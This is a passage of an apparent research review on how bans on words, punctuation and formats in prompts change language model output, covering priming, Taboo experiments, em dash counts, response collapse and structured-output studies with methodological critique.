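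The January version also classed 87.5% of 504 failures as "priming" failures, in which naming the word had supposedly made it more likely, and the rest as "override" failures, in which late layers outweighed a ban that had partly worked. The main sign of priming was greater attention to the forbidden word than to "do not", but Rana later found this sign about as often in successes as in failures. The January measurements for high-pressure prompts already showed similar attention in both outcomes. The forbidden word received 20.5% of the attention within the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes, while "do not" received 14.1% and 14.2%.

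The example chosen to illustrate override contains impossible figures. For a ban on "Real" as the currency of Brazil, it lists a suppression of 0.92 and a remaining probability of 0.82, which would require a starting probability of 1.74, and a probability can't exceed 1. The January paper nevertheless claimed to give the first complete account of how such failures arise in large language models, based on one model with seven billion parameters. The behavioural finding that violations rise with pressure doesn't depend on any of these claims.

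### Whether naming a word makes it more likely

Priming is still a reasonable hypothesis, because language models often repeat words from earlier in the text, and an instruction that bans a word has to include it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis on nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to.

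Each prompt contained an introduction to a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain noun, and then up to 1,024 tokens of other text. This text was a passage on the same topic, grammatical filler or a restatement of what came before. A matched neutral prompt left out the ban. The researchers measured the probability of the forbidden noun as the next token, without having the models write answers. They report that the ban raised this probability, an effect they call ironic rebound. It was strongest with text on the same topic and weakest with restatements. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or no rebound.

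Their main measure of rebound compares the noun's probability at each length of added text with its probability when the added text is longest. But a word may well be more likely shortly after a mention than a thousand tokens later, whether the mention was a ban or a request. The neutral prompt is a better comparison, but it omits both the noun and the ban, so it can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention either. A third prompt that named the noun without forbidding it would separate them. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, and such a model is unlikely to treat "do not mention" as a rule. A noun whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004 has become four times as likely but will still hardly ever appear.

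Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens, one at a time. Typically 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and the strongest were in layers 12 to 17. Middle layers could start an effect that becomes readable only near the end, which would reconcile this result with the late layers in Rana's study. Disabling a head tests whether it contributes to the rebound, while the logit lens, which Rana used, shows when the effect becomes readable. The two studies also used different models.

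Semantic pressure and priming matter most for different words. If the model already gives a word a probability of 0.9, mentioning the word can't raise it much, and Rana found that his bans lowered the forbidden word's probability on average. But mentioning a word the model would almost never have used might well make it more frequent. The violation rate v would then be higher than the baseline b, which is the clearest sign of priming in ordinary output. We can't tell from Rana's lowest group whether this happens, because it covers pressures from 0 to 0.2. A violation rate of 5% is an increase if the words' average pressure was 1%, but a decrease if it was 10%.

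### Forbidden words in a guessing game

The one-word task gives a model little room to get around a ban. There is more room in the party game Taboo, where a player must describe a target word without using the most obvious related words. Candussio and colleagues tested Google's small Gemma-3-4b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 194 Italian Taboo cards, with a limit of 30 words per description. OpenAI's model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and they tested it with and without this step.

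In addition to a baseline, a prompt restriction, a mask and backtracking, the researchers tried steering on Gemma. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal representation into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to it. As the model wrote, they pushed its representation away from the average direction of those features. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

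In the table below, an exact violation is a forbidden word itself, and a related form is a word that shares a forbidden word's stem or dictionary form. "Target leaked" means the description contained the word it was meant to describe. The last column shows how often the target's first token was among Gemma's ten most probable guesses given the description.

| Model and constraint | Fully compliant | Exact violation | Related form only | Target leaked | In Gemma's top ten guesses |
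|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemma, prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemma, mask | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, backtracking | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| Gemma, steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 11.9% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, none | 24.7% | 55.2% | 14.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, prompt | 72.2% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 18.6% |
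| gpt-oss without reasoning, mask | 82.5% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, backtracking | 82.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, none | 34.0% | 45.9% | 17.5% | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, prompt | 97.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, mask | 92.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | 19.6% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, backtracking | 87.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 20.6% |

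**Related word forms.** With the ban in the prompt, Gemma's exact violations fell by 95%, while descriptions with only a related form fell by 63%. The prompt had explicitly forbidden words with the same root, so the model followed the rule better for the listed words than for their relatives. The true difference may be smaller or larger, because a description with both kinds of violation doesn't count as "related form only" but enters that category if it loses the exact word and keeps the related one. Counting every related form with and without the ban would avoid the problem.

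People also often use related forms when they play. When the researchers had people describe cards aloud without preparation, 97.4% of the descriptions avoided the exact words, but only 82.1% also avoided related forms. For written descriptions that people had time to think about, the figures were 100% and 97.5%. So a related form left in a text suggests that the writer was avoiding a word, but it doesn't indicate whether the writer was a language model.

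Compliance with the prompt restriction rose from 72.2% to 97.4% when gpt-oss could reason first. Candussio and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the model enforce the rule, plausibly because a model that drafts a description can check it against the list. However, they applied a repetition penalty only in the reasoning condition. Such a penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and in common software this includes tokens in the prompt, where the forbidden words are listed. The penalty could therefore have acted as a weak mask on those words. Consistent with this, the target word, which is also in the prompt, leaked less often with reasoning even in the baseline (4.1% against 12.9%). Running both conditions with the same penalty would show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

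The prompt never told the models not to use the target word. Masking the forbidden words raised the share of gpt-oss's descriptions that leaked the target from a baseline of 12.9% to 17.5% without reasoning, and from 4.1% to 7.7% with reasoning. Backtracking raised it to 17.5% and 12.4%, respectively. A strict block on some words can thus push a model towards a closely related, unlisted word. The prompt restriction reduced leaks in both versions of gpt-oss, perhaps because a list of forbidden words makes the type of game clearer.

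A model that avoids a word may still express its meaning, and one way to measure this is how easily a reader can guess the target. When the prompt banned the word, Gemma's descriptions became much harder to guess, with the target in the top ten for 11.3% of cards instead of 24.7%. When the word's tokens were masked, the figure was 17.5%. The researchers suggest that masking forces the model into precise paraphrases, whereas an instruction makes it cautious and vague. For gpt-oss without reasoning, however, the ban in the prompt had almost no effect on guessing (18.6% against 17.5%), and masked descriptions were easier to guess than unconstrained ones. More than one in six of those masked descriptions contained the answer, so they are poor evidence of good paraphrasing.

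Human guesses followed a similar order. People identified the target in 38.1% of guesses (24 of 63) for descriptions produced with a mask or backtracking, 31.0% (9 of 29) for steering and 23.4% (15 of 64) for a prompt restriction. If masked and prompted descriptions were equally easy to guess, a gap this large between them would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. Leaked target words may also have widened the gap.

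Steered descriptions appear informative for their level of compliance, and Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering preserves the associations around a forbidden word. But 31.4% of these descriptions still contained an exact forbidden word, which is usually the best clue. In the human test, 44.8% of the steered descriptions also switched into English, French, Spanish or another language, compared with 6.4% under a mask or backtracking and none under a prompt restriction. Other descriptions were in fluent Italian but described the wrong thing. Gemma described semolina as a hard bump on the skin when steered and as a small, often salty drop of liquid under a constraint during generation. A fluency score would miss such errors, so a test of paraphrase has to check the meaning too.

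### Named words and the register around them

A register is the style of language that suits a particular situation, such as poetic or technical language. A developer who bans a few poetic words usually wants to remove the whole register. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a month in which nine of the authors' colleagues used Lita, a Japanese-language AI companion built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Lita chatted with them on the workplace messaging service Slack and sometimes started conversations itself. It was meant to talk casually, like a child in the later years of primary school.

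During early testing, the developers told Lita in one line not to sound like a poem. The output remained too poetic, so they added an explicit list of forbidden expressions, with examples, and later refined it. These rules were in the prompt for Lita's messages but not in a separate prompt for private notes, in which the system recorded what it had "noticed" about itself. The researchers compared the two kinds of text with each other and with the colleagues' own messages:

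| Text | Contains a named forbidden expression | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies, with the ban | 1.1% | 5.35 |
| Messages that Lita started, with the ban | 0.9% | 5.46 |
| Private notes, without the ban | 17.4% | 10.62 |
| Colleagues' messages | 0.0% | 2.50 |

The expressions on the list nearly disappeared from the messages. Words for sounds and other sensations, which were not on the list, remained 2.1 to 2.2 times as frequent as in the colleagues' writing. The difference was clearest for sound, since words related to it appeared in 18.2% of the messages that Lita started and 3.5% of the colleagues' messages. At least one colleague wrote that Lita had a strong fixation on sound.

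The competition view would predict this if a ban lowers the probability of the words it names and leaves the model's preference for the style mostly intact. However, the comparison was not randomised. The notes differ from the messages in purpose as well as in the ban, and asking a model what it has noticed about itself, as the prompt for the notes did, invites reflective language. The prompt also included two example openings, and 99.5% of the notes began with one of them. Ikeda and Ishikawa first attributed this uniformity to the model's own style, but withdrew the claim when they found the examples.

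The comparison with the colleagues has a different limitation, because people are not a baseline for the model. Without the ban, the same system might have used sensory words at four times the human rate, in which case the ban would have halved them. The notes contain about twice as many sensory words as the messages, which is compatible with such a spillover, but the notes' different purpose could also explain this. The researchers also chose the sensory categories after one of the colleagues had complained about the style, which makes a high count more likely. A better test would send the same user messages to the model with and without the list and count both the named words and a set of unnamed words chosen in advance. If the ban affects only the words it names, the unnamed words should be equally frequent in both conditions.

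### Punctuation that persists or moves

The list also forbade ellipses, yet they appeared in 13.0% of Lita's replies, about 12 times as often as the named expressions. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that the ban worked better on words than on punctuation. A difference in semantic pressure could explain this, since an ellipsis fits almost anywhere in a casual message while a particular poetic phrase does not. Without a count of ellipses in unconstrained replies, we can't tell how much the ban reduced their use.

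*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured baseline em dash use by having twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without constraints and then with an instruction to use plain prose without headings, lists or bold text. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words without constraints and 9.1 under the formatting ban, which did not mention dashes. An explicit ban on em dashes lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 10.6 to 3.86 and DeepSeek V3's from 6.95 to 1.57. These reductions of 64% and 77% are well short of full compliance. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes even without constraints, so a ban could not have lowered their count.

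Freeburg also counted em dashes in eight published essays by people and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. The ban brought GPT-4.1's rate close to that average, so the remaining em dashes would look unremarkable to a reader who hadn't seen the essays it wrote without the ban.

Counting only one character can also make substitution look like removal. Freeburg counted only em dashes, so a model that switched to double hyphens, commas or brackets would appear to comply as well as one that wrote simpler sentences. Counting all the marks that can interrupt or join clauses would separate these cases. Suppose that a model's output contains 10 em dashes, 50 commas and 4 pairs of brackets per 1,000 words without a ban, and 1 em dash, 58 commas and 5 pairs of brackets with one. The total is 64 both times, so the model has kept its sentence structure and swapped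 the marks. If the commas and brackets had stayed at 50 and 4, the model would have removed the interruptions themselves.

### Bans on verbal habits

Developers face the same problem when they try to suppress a habit with a prompt. OpenAI found that "goblin" was one of several creature words its models overused. "Gremlin" had become 52% more frequent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and a search of the training data for GPT-5.5 turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A count of "goblin" alone would have missed most of these words. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a count of every animal would have included ordinary uses.

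Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the Codex instruction, which names six creatures and then extends the ban to "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The general clause covers substitutes that a list would miss, but it makes violations harder to count because someone has to judge whether each animal was relevant.

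Anthropic similarly tells Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", in a passage of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the software blogger Willison quotes. The passage adds that Claude is honest by default and can state its point directly, so it offers an alternative along with the ban. Willison also wonders whether an example about axolotls elsewhere in the prompt will make the model slightly more likely to think of them, which applies the priming hypothesis to a word that nobody has forbidden.

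Habits like these differ from Rana's one-word answers because the word has many chances to appear in each answer. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of writing "honestly" at each token. About 63% of its 500-token answers will contain the word at least once. If a ban halves the chance at every token, 39% of answers will still contain it. A user who sees the word in two answers out of five may conclude that the ban has no effect, even though it has halved the word's frequency. Reporting both occurrences per 1,000 words and the share of answers with a violation would show how much the ban reduced the word's frequency and how many answers still contain it.

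OpenAI's post does not report how often creatures appeared in Codex's output after the company added the goblin instruction. It does include a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so outside researchers could run the same coding tasks both ways and count how often creatures appear.

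## The view that a constraint triggers a different kind of answer

Response collapse is a change in the rest of the answer, beyond the forbidden word and related words that the competition view covers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues introduced the idea. In their experiments, banning commas cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average answer from 685 tokens to 297 and removed most of the headings, lists and bold text. If any ban can trigger such a change, the size of a constraint's effect may be a poor measure of how much the model needed the forbidden item.

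### How much the answers lose

The 40 questions need long answers, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" and "How can I improve my public speaking skills?". The researchers ran each question without a ban and with each of eight bans. Three open models answered three times per condition, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered once. Another language model, the judge, read two answers to the same question in random order, one written without a ban and one written under a ban, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table shows how far the average rating fell under each ban, with GPT-4o as the judge.

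| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 31.0% | 71.0% | 23.5% | 42.1% |
| Colons | 28.3% | 44.3% | 17.0% | 30.4% |
| Semicolons | 25.6% | 41.5% | 12.8% | 32.6% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 18.4% | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| The word "the" | 24.2% | 50.7% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| Five connectives | 22.5% | 36.5% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| Commas and colons | 31.7% | 71.1% | 35.1% | 41.2% |
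| Commas and lists | 26.6% | 51.0% | 10.9% | 26.7% |
| All eight bans | 25.9% | 48.1% | 17.4% | 31.0% |

These models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to answer requests. Across seven such models, the average loss ranged from 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Two more recent open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each lost about 38%. Losses on Llama and Mistral were slightly larger when the judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's judges. On MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, three of the bans led to a loss of 17% for Llama and 40.5% for Qwen. Llama's short answers to maths questions showed no loss, while Qwen's showed a loss of 51%.

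Counting the factual claims that survive measures lost content more directly than a ten-point scale, on which a 26% drop does not mean that 26% of the content is missing. The researchers did this count for eight of the questions. Averaged over the three open models and all eight bans, 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length survived. They conclude that the models drop content rather than padding.

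This check does not account for sampling variation, since a second unconstrained answer would also omit some of the first one's claims. The list ban results suggest how many. Under this ban, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its baseline answers but contained only 59% of their claims. Llama's answers were 92.5% as long as its baseline answers and also contained 59% of their claims, hardly more than the 55% they contained under the comma ban at half the length. If two unconstrained answers also share about 60% of their claims, most of the apparent loss is sampling variation. That figure is only a guess, because the list ban may itself change which points a model makes. Running the same check on pairs of baseline answers would measure the overlap directly.

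The human ratings are better evidence that readers get less from the constrained answers. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering compared 320 pairs of answers per model without knowing which were constrained or how. They rated the constrained answers lower on comprehensiveness, by 27.0% for Llama, 17.4% for Mistral and 46.9% for Qwen, which is close to GPT-4o's figures.

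The raters also scored conciseness and readability, so that the researchers could distinguish missing information from unattractive writing. According to the paper, information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for these surface qualities. However, its information average leaves out correctness, which the paper lists as an information criterion. Correctness fell by only 6% to 22%, and including it lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.0. Conciseness scores also fell, by 5.5% to 27.3%, even though most of the answers were much shorter. Raters had instructions not to count a short answer with little in it as concise, which may partly explain the drop, but a poor overall impression may also have lowered every score.

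### Why single scores missed most of the loss

Many evaluations show a judge one answer at a time. When GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answers this way, the bans appeared to lower quality by an average of only 3.5%. When it saw the two answers side by side, the measured loss was 23.4%. For the list ban, the measured loss was zero with single scoring and 12.9% with side-by-side comparison.

The researchers' explanation is that a short answer made of accurate, well-formed sentences looks good until the judge sees what a fuller answer contains. The scores for answers judged alone fit this explanation, since they differed little between conditions. Baseline answers averaged 8.54 out of 10, and the averages for the eight bans fell between 7.94 and 8.54.

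But the judge also answered different questions in the two tests. In single scoring, it rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. A short answer can do well on clarity. In the side-by-side test, it rated comprehensiveness, and was told to use the full scale and to give credit for "structured explanation". A model that can't use lists or colons has fewer ways to show structure. Some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4% may therefore come from the wording of the questions. Asking the judge the same questions in both formats would show how much.

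An answer's side-by-side rating also depends on the answer it is paired with. Mistral's baseline answers averaged 8.15 next to answers without lists but 8.90 next to the much weaker answers without commas and colons. Side-by-side rating is therefore good for detecting a difference between two sets of answers but less reliable for measuring its size. Token counts, which don't depend on a judge, confirm that single scoring missed a large change. Under the comma ban, Llama's answers lost 57% of their length and 41% of their distinct content words.

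### Whether the model fails to plan

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call response collapse a planning failure. They mean that the model could write a full answer under the ban but commits to a short one before it starts writing.

Part of the evidence for this view comes from a two-pass test on 20 question-and-ban combinations per model, where the ban was on either commas or "the". The model first answered freely, then rewrote its answer under the ban. The rewritten answers kept 96% of the baseline length for Llama, 91% for Mistral and 59% for Qwen. Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words when unconstrained and in 55 when it had to avoid "the" from the start. When it rewrote the free answer without "the", it used 323 words and kept all seven numbered steps. Qwen had more difficulty with the comma ban, under which its answers rose from 9% of the baseline length in one pass to only 40% in two.

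So Llama and Mistral, at least, can write long texts under these bans. But the test doesn't show why they don't do so in one pass, because the free draft gives them both the content and a length to aim for. If they treat "do not use any commas" as a request for something brief and simple, they would write a short answer in one pass and a long one when asked to rewrite a long text, as observed. A one-pass prompt that bans commas and also asks for a detailed answer of about 700 tokens would help separate the explanations. If the length returned, the models had probably been treating the ban as a request for brevity.

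**Are long compliant answers improbable?** On the exact-conditioning view, answers without commas are short because long texts without commas are rare. The researchers argue against a related explanation using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)).

The researchers computed perplexity with the base models, the versions before instruction tuning. For Llama, the rewritten answers scored 2.0, close to the 1.8 of free answers, while the short one-pass answers scored 2.5. For Qwen, the rewritten answers scored 5.1 and the short ones 5.6. The researchers regard the Qwen result as their best single piece of evidence that the model isn't simply drifting towards more probable text.

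But perplexity is an average per token, so it hides the effect of length. A text of N tokens with perplexity q has a total probability of q^(−N). At Qwen's values, a short answer of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^(−75), while a rewritten one of 500 tokens has about 10^(−354). There are also far more possible long texts than short ones, so we can't tell from either number how much probability long compliant answers have together. Exact conditioning also concerns the instruction-tuned model's own distribution, not the base model's. For Mistral, the short answers have the lower perplexity, at 2.2 compared with 2.8 for the rewritten ones.

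**Can the length be predicted before the answer starts?** The researchers recorded each model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict the length of the answer. They used 120 prompts per model: the 40 questions without a ban, with commas banned and with "the" banned. They report

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the length of an answer, ŷᵢ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average length. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best R² was 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen-2.5. Across five models, it was higher where the loss of comprehensiveness was larger.

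A probe can reach such scores just by detecting the ban. Suppose that answers average 700 tokens at baseline and 300 under the ban, with a standard deviation of 100 within each group. A probe that detects only whether the prompt contains a ban would reach an R² of 0.78. If the ban shortened answers by only 150 tokens, the same probe would reach 0.33. We should therefore expect a higher R² in models with a larger collapse, even if the representation contains no plan. In Qwen-2.5, the R² was already 0.77 at the first of its 28 layers, which suggests that much of the prediction comes from recognising the ban. Training and testing the probe only on prompts with the same ban would remove this shortcut.

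Answer length is also predictable when there is no ban. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks to predict it from the representations of ordinary prompts. The predictions correlated positively with the actual lengths, strongly in instruction-tuned models and more weakly in base models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, by contrast, found negative R² values for base models (−4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen) and concluded that instruction tuning creates the representation of length. But they had only 30 samples per base model, and a regression on thousands of internal values can easily fit 30 samples by chance and then predict new lengths less accurately than guessing the average every time.

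### Base models under the same bans

The comparison with base models is more direct evidence that instruction tuning plays a role, though the evidence is stronger in some of the three families than in others. The table uses GPT-4o as the judge and averages over all eight bans.

| Model | Base: change in comprehensiveness | Base: baseline answer preferred | Tuned: change in comprehensiveness | Tuned: baseline answer preferred |
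|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | 55% | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | 45% | −48.1% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | 59% | −17.4% | 78.1% |

The bans slightly improved base Qwen's answers but roughly halved the tuned version's ratings. The averages for base Llama and base Mistral hide some large losses. Base Llama lost 18% under the comma ban, 20% under the semicolon ban and 23% without "the", but gained 12% when the prompt banned lists. Tuned Llama lost 24% without "the", almost the same as the base version. Base Mistral also lost 24% under that ban, more than the 20% its tuned version lost. The base models' losses were less consistent from question to question, and their ratings started near 6, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. But the claim that base models show no systematic collapse still fits Qwen much better than Llama or Mistral.

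A base model may also ignore the ban. If its answers still contain commas, we can't tell from their normal length how it would write without them. The paper gives compliance rates for only two of the instruction-tuned models. Enforcing the ban with a decoding mask in both versions would ensure compliance, but it would no longer test how the models respond to a ban in the prompt. It would be simpler to compare only the base-model answers that obey the ban with baseline answers to the same questions.

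### Whether the forbidden token matters

The researchers propose that instruction tuning teaches a small set of templates for good answers, such as a bold title followed by numbered steps. When a ban blocks a token the templates depend on, the model has no other way to write a full answer, so it gives a minimal one. If so, bans on tokens central to the templates should do the most damage.

The semicolon is a useful test because most prose contains far fewer semicolons than commas. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, banning semicolons reduced the comprehensiveness of Llama's answers by 24.4%, and banning commas reduced it by 27.0%. On the eight questions used to count claims, Llama's answers kept 53.6% of their length without semicolons and 51.8% without commas. Exact conditioning can't easily explain these results, because under it banning a common mark should shorten answers a lot and banning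 a rare one only a little. The template explanation can't easily explain them either, unless Llama's templates depend on semicolons. The similar losses suggest that, for Llama, the presence of a ban matters more than which token is banned.

The forbidden token matters more in the other models. In GPT-4o's ratings, the semicolon ban caused 77% as much loss as the comma ban for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Qwen and 54% for Mistral. Plausibly, any punctuation ban causes part of the loss, and the difficulty of writing without commas adds the rest. However, semicolons may not be rare in every model's answers. Qwen used them in 16.7% of its answers even when the prompt forbade them, perhaps partly in program code, where they often end a statement. Counting semicolons in the baseline answers would settle this.

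The other bans also fit the template explanation poorly. "The" is the most common word in English, yet banning it caused slightly smaller losses in Llama and GPT-4o-mini than banning semicolons did. The list ban interferes with the templates most directly, since it forbids bullet points and numbered steps, but it caused the smallest loss in all four models. Adding the list ban to the comma ban reduced the loss, from 71% to 51% for Qwen and from 42% to 27% for GPT-4o-mini.

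An extra ban should not make a full answer easier to write. But the list ban was the only one with a positive request, "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which specifies what kind of answer to give instead. This suggests that the models shorten their answers partly because a ban alone does not make clear what the user wants. Adding the same request to the comma ban, without forbidding lists, would test this.

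### Bans that companies might really use

Few users would ask for an explanation of gradient descent without commas. The researchers therefore also tested four instructions that a company might put in a prompt. The losses, again in GPT-4o's ratings, were:

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | 12.6% | 20.2% |
| Do not open with a pleasantry | 17.6% | 40.4% |
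| Hedge claims with words such as "may" | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| Use plain language | 33.1% | 50.1% |

The plain-language result is partly intended, because the instruction requires short sentences without technical terms. The other three instructions set no limit on length or detail. Following the instruction to hedge even requires adding words, yet both models lost about a quarter of their comprehensiveness.

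The most surprising result comes from the ban on pleasantries. The model must skip openings such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!" and begin with the first substantive sentence. Under this ban, Qwen's answers shrank from an average of 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that the pleasantry acts as a trigger, without which the model doesn't enter the mode in which it writes full answers.

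The unconstrained answers printed as examples have no pleasantries. Qwen's explanation of vaccines opens with "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", and Llama's answer on gradient descent opens with a bold title. If most baseline answers begin this way, the ban on pleasantries removed almost nothing, and the loss must come from the instruction itself. The wording may have contributed, because "start directly" could suggest the user is in a hurry. Counting the pleasantries in the baseline answers would show whether there was any trigger to remove.

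### A ban on a word that would never occur

The cleanest test of whether the presence of a ban is enough to change the answer would forbid something the model would never write anyway. For example, a prompt could ask how encryption works and forbid the word "walrus". Exact conditioning predicts no change, because practically every answer is already permitted. The template explanation also predicts no change, and the competition view predicts at most that the word would occasionally appear through priming. If the answers still became much shorter, the cause would have to be the extra sentence in the prompt. A matched control that replaces the ban with a sentence such as "The walrus lives in the Arctic" would then show whether the model reacts to the ban or to any irrelevant addition. The loss under the walrus ban would also serve as a baseline for other bans. Under a comma ban, for instance,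 only the loss beyond that baseline could come from doing without commas.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, ran a similar test but measured accuracy rather than length. They gave 21 models tasks in mathematics, multi-step question answering and programming, and kept the tasks each model solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints that the answer already met, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. Then they asked the model to solve the task again with these constraints added to the prompt. Exact conditioning would make the original answer at least as probable as before, but the models often failed tasks they had already solved. On average across the three kinds of task, Llama-3.1-8B solved 70.8% of its tasks again and Qwen-2.5-7B 65.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust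 model in the test, solved 91.4%.

These figures overstate the harm because the score ignores tasks that a model fails at first but solves under the constraints. Any disturbance to the prompt will therefore lower the score. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded each mathematics question to match the length of its constrained version, without adding constraints. Six models then failed 2% to 7% of the tasks they had solved before, compared with 9% to 14% under the constraints. Qi and colleagues call the effect of length negligible, but it is about half of the total effect when averaged over the six models. The other half suggests that constraints can interfere with an answer even when the original answer already satisfied them.

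### Evidence from newer models

Nearly all the evidence for response collapse comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters and from GPT-4o-mini, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on them. The accuracy tests include somewhat newer systems, but the tests have produced conflicting results on whether a harmless constraint makes answers worse.

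In *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) banned models from using 20 filler words, such as "very" and "really", and expected no effect on reasoning. Across six models and seven kinds of task, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 89.7% among answers that obeyed the ban. Banning every form of "to be", which is much harder to avoid, raised accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. Jehu-Appiah proposes that any constraint that disturbs a model's fluent habits makes it reason more carefully.

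The increase varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 83.9% to 94.4%, but a longer prompt with advice on reasoning and no ban raised it further, to 97.2%, so extra instructions may explain this model's improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 58.8% to 83.1%, but only 182 of its planned 520 answers without a ban were usable, so the answers with and without the ban may cover different questions. GPT-4o-mini, the only model that also appears in the main collapse experiment, fell slightly, from 84.0% to 82.7%. These results are compatible with response collapse, because a short answer may be correct and still leave out most of what a reader would want to know.

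Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which could resemble the two-pass test, since a model might avoid the collapse by drafting a full answer and then removing the commas. But *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in all five sizes tested, obeyed a comma ban less often with reasoning switched on. This result doesn't show whether reasoning affects the length of the answers, because a model that breaks the ban may well still give a full answer.

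## The view that much of the change has other causes

A constrained prompt usually differs from its baseline in more than the constraint. It is longer, often asks for more, and may leave less space for the answer. Sceptics argue that these differences, along with mistakes in scoring, cause much of the change that researchers attribute to constraints. They have the most data for required formats, which dictate the form of an answer but not its content.

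The most common such format is JSON, which software uses to exchange data as named fields. In JSON, the answer to a maths problem might be `{"reasoning": "9 eggs at $2 each", "answer": 18}`. XML and YAML are similar. Most studies of formats use questions with a right answer, so they can compare accuracy instead of ratings of comprehensiveness.

### Comparable prompts

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. The schema, the list of fields an answer must contain, had only two fields: one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Will Kurt then ran experiments on the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results. He blamed the earlier finding on prompts that differed in more than the format.

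Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recount this exchange in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* and made the prompts more comparable. Their prompt without a format asked for the reasoning steps and the final answer, as the others did. They gave GPT-4o eight kinds of task in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and repeated each with several personas, such as a detective or a chef, so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording. Their statistical test uses only the questions that the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. If the format has no effect, the model should get about as many of these questions right in one format as in the other.

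The paper reports no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted once at a 5% significance threshold and once at 10%. Two combinations passed at 5% and three at 10%. If formats never mattered, chance would produce about 1.2 and 2.4. The three effects also differ in direction. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking swapped objects from 99.2% to 96.5%. YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%, but lowered it at judging whether code compiles from 83.1% to 79.1%.

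But the tests could easily have missed real effects. One task had only 40 questions, and GPT-4o scored 25.0% on it in plain text and 33.0% in JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some other tasks were easy for the model, which solved 95.4% of the school maths problems in plain text. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in wording, since two very different texts can reach the same answer.

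### The request and the decoder

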